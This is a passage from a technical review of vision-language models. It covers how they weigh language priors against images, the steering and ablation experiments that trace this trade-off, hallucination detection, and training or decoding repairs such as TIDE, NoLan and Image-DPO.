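When the question was about the colour of "this" object, changing the colour in the picture reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points, and most of the errors were disagreements about similar hues, such as gold and orange. When the question was about the colour of "most" such objects, accuracy fell by about 40 points or more, because the models often gave the colour in the picture instead of the usual one.

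These results show that language priors don't always determine a model's answer. The models had the relevant knowledge, since they answered "most" questions well with ordinary pictures, and the question named the object, which should have helped them recall what they knew. Yet they usually answered from the picture, even when they shouldn't have. One possible reason is that people who attach a picture usually want to know about it, so training may teach models to treat the picture as the subject of any question.

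By contrast, models from the same year averaged about 2% accuracy on the five-legged animals, probably because the visual evidence is weaker. A strawberry's colour covers most of the object, and Visual CounterFact shows objects against a plain background. An extra leg is a small part of the picture and easy to confuse with the other four.

Even with colours, models sometimes favour the prior over the image. In the tests by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the altered colour ended up ahead of the usual one in 58% of cases for the 8B version of InternVL2, 87% for the 26B version and 96% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

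### Steering between the picture and the prior

To find a steering vector, Golovanevsky and colleagues gave a model the same altered picture with each of the two questions and recorded the activations at the last position in the sequence. The vector for a layer is the average difference:

steering vector = average of (activation for "this" − activation for "most")

Adding this vector at several consecutive layers pushes the model towards the colour in the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the usual colour. At the best layers, steering towards the picture succeeded for an average of 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers. Steering towards the usual answer succeeded less often, averaging about 53% for colour and 42% for size. The researchers tested steering only on inputs that each model got wrong without it, so these rates don't show how many correct answers steering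 would turn into wrong ones.

The vector clearly affects the answer, but it may represent which question the user asked. A model needs to distinguish "this" from "most" whether or not the picture conflicts with its knowledge. Adding the vector could therefore work like rewording the question, without correcting whatever makes a model misread a picture. It doesn't exactly imitate rewording, though, because it shifted attention towards the image much more than changing "most" to "this" did.

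### The heads behind the usual answer

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, traced the same conflict to individual attention heads. They showed five models recoloured objects and asked what colour the object was "here" or what colour it "usually" is. Patching identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads as important, mostly in the second half of each model. When the researchers ablated the heads that promoted the right kind of answer, 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers changed, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers did.

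They conclude that the model reports the picture by default and needs these heads to give the usual answer. As with the steering vector, the heads may simply respond to the word "usually". A check instead identified heads by varying the picture and keeping the question the same. Ablating those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The asymmetry remains but is smaller than in the main experiment.

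The same heads affect more than answers about colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on WHOOPS!, a collection of strange scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same heads, including 19 of 21 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Ablation changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on general knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a similar overlap in heads between Visual CounterFact and a related collection. Of the 20 heads that most favoured answers based on the picture, 13 were the same for both collections in one model and 14 in another. In a model with about 1,000 heads, two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average.

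This is good evidence that one mechanism handles several kinds of conflict between a picture and general knowledge. However, Lietzow and colleagues only analysed examples where the model answered both questions as intended, so they left out the failure that concerns us here, where a model gives the usual colour when asked about the picture. The heads that produce "red" when a user asks for the usual colour may also produce "four" for a five-legged dog, but they didn't test that.

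The results also depend on the method. Golovanevsky and colleagues translated each layer's activations into words and found that the usual answer tends to emerge first, with the picture overriding it later. Lietzow and colleagues used patching and found that visual information can change the answer at earlier layers than prior knowledge can. The first method shows which word scores highest at an intermediate layer, while the second shows whether changing that layer affects the final answer, so prior knowledge and visual information needn't appear in the same order under both methods.

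Patching only the last position had almost no effect in the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues but a large effect in the one by Lietzow and colleagues. A likely explanation is that the first study changed the picture and patched a layer early enough that later layers could still draw on the original image positions. The second study changed the question and found its effects in late layers, where the answer was nearly settled.

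### Dependence on the image in object hallucination

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) studied object hallucination in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, using a measure much like the one in Mirage Probes. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photographs, then ran the same descriptions through the model without the photographs. They recorded the final layer's activations at each token in both runs and trained classifiers to predict whether the token belonged to hallucinated content. Object detectors supplied the labels.

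Always guessing "accurate" would be right for 73% of the tokens. The reported results imply an accuracy of about 81% for a classifier that used only the run without the photograph, 82% for one that used only the run with it, and 86% for one that used the difference between the two. The difference was the best signal, but the classifier that used only the run without the photograph achieved about two thirds of the same gain over guessing. Sun and colleagues think that this classifier learned where in a description hallucinations usually occur. The descriptions may also contain information from the photographs.

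Another of their results suggests that some of these errors arise while the model is generating text. When they asked LLaVA whether each object in its own descriptions was in the photograph, it answered "no" about 10% of the time, and the object detectors' results tended to match. In such cases, the model could apparently detect that the object was absent but had mentioned it anyway.

Sun and colleagues used the classifier to choose between candidate sentences and remove doubtful ones. With their mildest filter, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.2% to 34.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 79.5% to 73.8%. The signal is therefore useful for finding hallucinations, but the experiment doesn't show that it causes them, because the researchers never changed the activations.

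Fang and colleagues, who didn't change activations either, reworded the text so that it favoured the wrong answer less strongly. For example, they changed "a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her" to "a mushroom that a woman is holding in front of her". Both versions describe the same picture, but such rewording could change which word a model put in a blank, even when it answered the same questions about the picture correctly. They selected 500 such pairs to show that this can happen, so the pairs don't indicate how often it does. They also note that rewording changes more than the strength of the prior.

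Their other results suggest it isn't very common. When a model had correctly answered all the simpler questions about a picture, it also filled the blank correctly at least 89.9% of the time, even when the text alone very strongly favoured another word. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points higher when that preference was weaker, but the samples are small, so each gap could be due to chance.

### Testing for a shared component

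None of these studies looked for the same head or direction in all three failures:

| Study | Failure or task | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Levi and colleagues | Blind answering | Question wording and whether there was an image |
| Sun and colleagues | Object hallucination | Which sentences to keep |
| Fang and colleagues | Wrong word favoured by the text | Wording of the text |
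| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Conflicts over colour and size | Activations at the last position |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Conflicts over colour and size | Activations at one position or all of them |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Conflicts over colour and in strange scenes | Outputs of attention heads |

Blind answering and object hallucination are the most closely linked of the three, because the difference between activations with and without the image helps to identify both. But like the earlier comparisons of outputs, that difference doesn't show why the image had little influence.

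A direct test would check one model for all three failures. Researchers could ask the model how many legs a five-legged dog has and whether there is a fork in a photo of a table after erasing the fork, then repeat both questions with an all-black image. A black image is better than no image because it keeps the token positions the same. They would find the attention heads that produce the answer "four", using only cases where the model gives that answer for the five-legged dog. They would then ablate the same heads in the fork and black-image cases, and repeat the procedure using each of those cases in turn to select the heads.

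The three explanations predict different results. If language priors are the common cause, ablating the heads should make the model less likely to say that the five-legged dog has four legs, report forks that aren't there, or give its usual answers to the black image. On the training view, ablation might change which answer the model gives to the black image, but it wouldn't make the model decline to answer. A separate direction representing whether the input is usable should control whether it declines, and steering along that direction shouldn't help the model count five legs. If poor perception causes the errors about legs and forks, replacing the image vectors with those from a clearer copy of the picture should reduce these errors more than ablating the heads does, but it shouldn't help with the black image.

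The researchers would therefore need to record which answer the model gives and whether it declines. They would also need to ablate the same number of random heads for comparison, and to include pictures of ordinary dogs and of tables with forks. Otherwise, a model that had only become more likely to say "no" or to avoid "four" would appear to have improved. Some late heads write the chosen word into the output whatever the question is, so finding the same heads in all three failures would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the model still answered correctly about ordinary pictures without them.

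Testing models with a wrong image would also be useful. If the photograph shows another person's four-legged dog, ablating heads that favour the usual answer shouldn't help, because the picture also supports "four". The model could point out the mismatch only if it had a component that represents whether the image belongs with the question.

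## Whether repairing one failure repairs the others

Repairing one failure can test whether all three have the same cause. If they do, removing that cause should reduce all three. If a repair nearly eliminates one failure but leaves the others unchanged, the others must have some further cause.

Whether or not a second failure improves along with the first, the result can mislead. Both may improve because the model got better in general, or because the repair worked for reasons its designers didn't intend, as HINT did. If the second failure doesn't improve, that means little unless the repair worked on the first failure in the same model and the second test was precise enough to detect a change.

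### Teaching a model to decline

TIDE, the training method from Ahmed and colleagues, targets blind answering. Its first stage trains only the connector, so that the correct image matches each question better than four other images do. The second stage trains a small set of weights added to the language model, using 3,000 questions, each paired with all four kinds of image from the researchers' tests. The model learns to give the reference answer for the correct image, to say that the black image is blank, and to say that a wrong image, from the same domain or another, doesn't show what the question is about.

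Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models with the same settings, repeating the training for three of them with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in all. Mirage rates on 1,000 held-out questions fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across these configurations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B by type of image, averaged over four training runs.

| Image supplied | Measure | Before | After |
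|---|---|---|---|
| All black | Mirage rate | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Mirage rate | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage rate | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The repair also works on questions from MMStar, a benchmark not used in training. One trained model's mirage rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and its accuracy with the correct images hardly changed.

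The main drawback is false abstention, where the model declines valid questions. Its rate varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was highest in the runs with the lowest mirage rates. A second run of InternVL3-8B reached a mirage rate of 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

The absolute rates are uncertain because the judge makes errors. People labelled 420 of the responses, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.628 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but about 40% of the responses it called mirages were ones that people had not labelled as mirages. For one model, the mirage rate fell after training from 39.4% to 11.8% according to the human labels, and from 44.8% to 13.9% according to the judge. Both are reductions of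 about 70%, so the judge overstates how common mirages are but not how well the repair works.

A filter that leaves the model unchanged can do nearly as well as TIDE training. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, to reject questions whose image didn't seem to fit. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the filter and TIDE both gave a mirage rate of 6.0%, with false abstention of 25.8% for the filter and 29.2% for TIDE. TIDE kept more correct answers, and it did better than the filter on most other models at the same rate of false abstention. Still, the filter greatly reduced blind answering without changing the model's priors or its vision, so the model would hallucinate the same objects as before in any photograph that passed the filter.

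### Which training examples made the difference

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage of TIDE on different sets of examples to find out which examples matter. The table shows mirage rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | All three | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
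| Correct images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct and wrong, same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Correct and wrong, other domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 41.1% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Ordinary training on answerable questions with correct images raised accuracy on valid questions from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, leaving the model almost unable to decline. This is the most direct evidence for the training view.

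Answer length may explain part of the increase. The reference answers are typically three tokens long, and a model that replies with one word has no room to mention a problem with the image. Instructing the model to answer directly, without any training, raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. A longer reply may also describe the wrong image, and the judge doesn't count such replies as mirages. The extra training may therefore have taught the model a reply format that leaves out objections, rather than a stronger belief that the image is valid.

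Adding blank images to the training data removed every mirage on blank images but left the mirage rate on wrong images at 91.6%. The model had learned to recognise a black rectangle rather than to check whether an image supports an answer. So repairing one form of blind answering can leave another in place. Training on wrong images from the same domain helped more with wrong images from other domains than the reverse, probably because telling two X-rays apart is harder than telling an X-ray from an invoice.

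Two control experiments tested what the model has to learn from. In the first, the model practised declining unanswerable questions about correct images, using the same wording as in TIDE. Its mirage rate was 77.3%, so practice at refusing isn't enough. In the second, randomly chosen wrong images replaced the matched ones, and the mirage rate was 5.8%, about the same as with the full method. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the results don't show that hard examples are necessary. However, about 15% of the random images, nearly 900 of the 6,000, came from the same domain as the question, and these may have been enough to lower the rate.

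### Why similar wrong images remain difficult

A model can reject a black image without reading the question, and an image from another domain usually has the wrong subject. A same-domain image has the right general subject, so the model has to compare the image's details with the question. Larger models have the same difficulty. Before TIDE training, the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL had about half the 7B version's mirage rate on blank images (36.5%), but its rate on same-domain images was only slightly lower (30.2%).

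Some substituted images may still show what the question asks about. If the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the substitute is another patient's chest X-ray, the question can be answered from that image. TIDE nevertheless trains the model to say, falsely, that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. The researchers' check for faulty substitutions looked for matching answers combined with nearly identical questions or images, so it would miss an X-ray that supports a different answer to the same question.

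If a model can't tell a correct image from a wrong one, it declines both equally often, so its mirage rate and false abstention rate add up to 100%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on same-domain images, the sum was well below that but barely changed with training, going from 40.1% (37.5% + 2.6%) to 39.2% (24.4% + 14.8%). For blank images, the sum fell from 76.5% to 15.2%.

On this measure, TIDE made the model more willing to decline similar images but hardly better at telling them apart from correct ones. However, the score before training may make the model look better than it was, because an untrained model can avoid a mirage by describing the wrong image without noticing the mismatch.

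The remaining mirages are concentrated among wrong images that resemble the correct one. In one run, the model gave a mirage for 37.5% of the most similar wrong images and 1.8% of the least similar. Much of this difference is between domains, since chest X-rays resemble each other far more than photographs of shop signs do. Within a domain, the rates were 22.6% and 14.6%.

None of this tests how models handle unusual images. A model should decline to answer when it is given the wrong image, but it should answer "five" when asked how many legs a dog has in a photograph of a five-legged dog. A model that declined whenever a picture looked strange could have a low mirage rate and still fail on counterfactual images.

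The closest evidence comes from a test in which Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images. As the blur increased, false abstention in a TIDE-trained model rose from 29.2% to 63.0%. Whether that rise is an improvement or a fault depends on whether the blurred images were still readable.

### From blind answering to hallucination

Ahmed and colleagues tested one TIDE-trained model on HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 yes/no questions that includes visual illusions and edited versions of figures. Under the benchmark's official grading, accuracy went from 56.2% to 56.7%. The 95% interval for the change runs from −3.0 to +4.3 percentage points.

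The same training run had reduced the mirage rate from 45.0% to 14.4%, a cut of 68%. If it had also removed 68% of the errors on HallusionBench, accuracy would have risen to about 86%, which is well outside the interval. Removing a tenth as many errors would have added about 3 points, which is inside it. The test therefore rules out a large transfer but gives little evidence for or against a small one.

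Gains and losses may also offset each other in the overall score. The benchmark includes 178 questions without an image, for which an unclear answer counts as correct. The trained model declined to answer 80 of them, so the score partly reflects the behavior that TIDE trains.

Under a second scoring method, which looked for "yes" or "no" in the response, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 65.7% overall and from 58.8% to 49.5% on edited images. The official grading did not show the overall loss, and Ahmed and colleagues do not give separate official results for edited images. The models trained on TIDE's second stage also answered "yes" to between 55% and 67% of the questions that had an image, up from 30%. The correct answer was "yes" for 43% of those questions.

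A model that has become more likely to say "yes" may hallucinate more objects, even though it more often declines to answer when given the wrong image. HallusionBench isn't enough to test this, because its questions are not mainly about whether objects are present. Running POPE on the same models and counting false "yes" answers separately would be a better test.

### From hallucination to blind answering

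LRV-Instruction is a training set designed to reduce hallucination. Some of its instructions contain false claims about a valid image, such as a mention of an object that isn't there, and training teaches the model to reject them. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 LRV-Instruction examples, half with true premises and half with false ones, and the model's mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 73.9%.

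The increase in blind answering after this hallucination repair may come from the extra training on answerable questions, since training on correct images alone had raised the rate to 96.4%. The false-premise examples may even have limited the increase. Training on only the true half of LRV-Instruction would separate the two effects.

The researchers also report no measure of object hallucination for this model, so it isn't clear that the repair reduced it. LRV-Instruction was developed with a different model, and this was a single training run. The result is good evidence that learning to reject false claims about a valid image doesn't automatically teach a model to reject an invalid image, but weaker evidence that the two failures have different causes.

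### Changing how the model chooses its answer

Some repairs leave the model's weights alone and change how it chooses each token. NoLan, from Ren and colleagues, runs the model with and without the image and compares the scores of each possible token:

new score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without image)

The scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Visual contrastive decoding works on the same principle but replaces the text-only run with a run on a distorted copy of the image.

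Ren and colleagues describe NoLan as suppressing the language prior. In terms of the odds formula from the first section, however, the rule is equivalent to:

new odds = prior odds × (strength of the visual evidence)^(1 + α)

The correction leaves the prior unchanged and amplifies the evidence. With α = 1, the default in the simpler version of NoLan, it squares the evidence. The table shows the result for the earlier made-up numbers.

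| Case | Prior odds | Visual evidence | Usual result | Result with NoLan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with five legs | 99 to 1 for "four" | 20 to 1 for "five" | 5 to 1 for "four" | 4 to 1 for "five" |
| Table without a fork | 4 to 1 for a fork | 2 to 1 against | 2 to 1 for a fork | Even |
| No image | 99 to 1 for "four" | None | 99 to 1 for "four" | 99 to 1 for "four" |
| Another person's four-legged dog | 99 to 1 for "four" | 20 to 1 for "four" | 1,980 to 1 for "four" | 39,600 to 1 for "four" |

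NoLan can correct the count for the five-legged dog and make the fork less likely, so it could help with both failures even if their evidence is weak for different reasons. It can't help when there is no image, because the two runs are then identical and the correction is zero for any α. When the image is wrong, NoLan makes the model more confident. This failure to transfer follows from the arithmetic, so testing on a larger benchmark would not change it.

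NoLan's effect is less clear when the image is damaged. If noise makes a model slightly more likely to answer "unknown" than it would be without an image, NoLan will amplify that increase too.

Visual contrastive decoding is also limited because the distorted copy may keep some of the evidence, and the comparison isolates the prior only if the distortion removes most of it. Suppose the evidence left in the copy of the five-legged dog still favors "five" by 4 to 1. With the same rule and α = 1, the final odds are about even, compared with 4 to 1 for "five" under NoLan.

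A second version, NoLan-Plus, increases α when the two runs give similar results:

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1 ÷ γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the two KL divergences between the runs. The correction is meant to be stronger when the image has had little influence. But at the average divergences Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B, α would be about 1.59 for answers they class as hallucinations and 1.45 for the others. At those averages, the adaptive version mostly acts as a stronger fixed correction.

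Across several settings on POPE, Ren and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 6.45 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.21 for Qwen-VL-7B. Some of the gain could come from making the model's answers less random rather than from overcoming a prior. Suppose the question favours neither answer and the image supports the right one by 4 to 1. A model that samples its answer from these probabilities will be right 80% of the time. Squaring the evidence raises the odds to 16 to 1, and the model will then be right 94% of the time.

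Always choosing the most probable answer would also remove those random errors, without a second run of the model. Comparing NoLan with that simpler rule would show how much of the gain comes from cases where evidence from the image outweighs an expectation. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also needs checking, because giving more weight to that evidence can strengthen the effect of any misreading.

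### Training with damaged images

Luo and colleagues tried to make models depend more on the image through training. Their method, Image-DPO, keeps a question and its answer the same and pairs a good image with a corrupted one. They blurred the image, reduced it to coarse pixels or edited its content. The loss is:

loss = −log σ(α × (r for the good image − r for the corrupted image))

In this formula, r is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a scaling factor. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the answer's probability from 50% to 60% with the good image and lowers it from 40% to 20% with the blurred one, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.5. With α = 1, the loss falls to 0.40.

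The model can achieve the same loss by leaving the first probability unchanged and reducing the second from 40% to 12%. The loss therefore rewards a difference between the two probabilities but doesn't guarantee that the model reads the uncorrupted image better. It also doesn't specify what the model should say about the corrupted image.

Image-DPO improved results on both counterfactual images and object hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on ViLP's counterfactual images rose from 29.7% to 34.2%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.1% to 45.0%. For the 13B version, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.2% and the hallucination rate fell from 48.3% to 42.6%. The 7B model also improved on the ViLP pictures that fit the expected answer, from 71.3% to 75.0%, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid expected answers.

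This is the best evidence here that one repair can help with two of the failures, but the gains are small. On counterfactual images, the 7B model got 27 more of 600 answers right, but only 10 more when Luo and colleagues removed the misleading opening statements. The model may therefore mainly have become better at resisting misleading prompts. Its scores also rose slightly on two broader benchmarks, so general improvement could explain the gains as well as a shared cause could. The CHAIR results also don't include caption lengths, and shorter captions could explain some of the decrease.

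A third model, Cambrian-8B, improved from 8.7% to 20.8% on ViLP, but its original answers were often longer than the one word requested. Luo and colleagues estimated that accepting longer answers that were correct in context would have raised its original accuracy to 47.9%. Much of its gain could therefore come from following the required format.

### Hallucination repairs on counterfactual images

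Luo and colleagues tested other training methods on ViLP's counterfactual images. HA-DPO, RLHF-V, EOS and V-DPO are methods for reducing hallucination, while SIMA is a more general method in which a model learns from its own responses. Text-DPO is a control that generates data in the same way as Image-DPO but compares good and bad answers instead of good and bad images. All the results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

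| Extra training | With misleading statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 37.7% |
| HA-DPO | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| RLHF-V | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| EOS | 31.3% | 38.7% |
| V-DPO | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| SIMA | 27.8% | 36.2% |
| Text-DPO | 31.3% | 37.8% |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 39.3% |

The four hallucination repairs added an average of 1.2 percentage points with the misleading statements and 0.2 without them. If reducing object hallucination removed the main cause of errors on counterfactual images, the gains should have been larger.

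However, small gains are hard to detect with 600 questions. If a repair changed whether one answer in ten was correct, and was equally likely to help or harm each time, chance could easily move the total by 2.5 points in either direction. Only HA-DPO's gain with the misleading statements is larger than that.

Luo and colleagues used released versions of some of the four models but trained the RLHF-V and V-DPO versions themselves. They don't report hallucination rates for any of the four alongside the ViLP scores. If one of these models still hallucinated as much as the original, its ViLP score couldn't show whether reducing hallucination also improves performance on counterfactual images. Measuring hallucination and ViLP performance in the same models would show whether those that hallucinated less also improved on these images.

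Luo and colleagues did not measure blind answering with Image-DPO either. In the closest test, Ahmed and colleagues trained a connector directly with the image-comparison loss from their theory, and the mirage rate stayed near its original level. TIDE's first stage, which improves the match between questions and images, also failed to solve the problem alone. With that stage alone, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.0% to 72.6% according to the judge, but fell from 39.4% to 34.8% in the smaller human check. On both measures, most of the blind answering remained until the model was trained to decline to answer.
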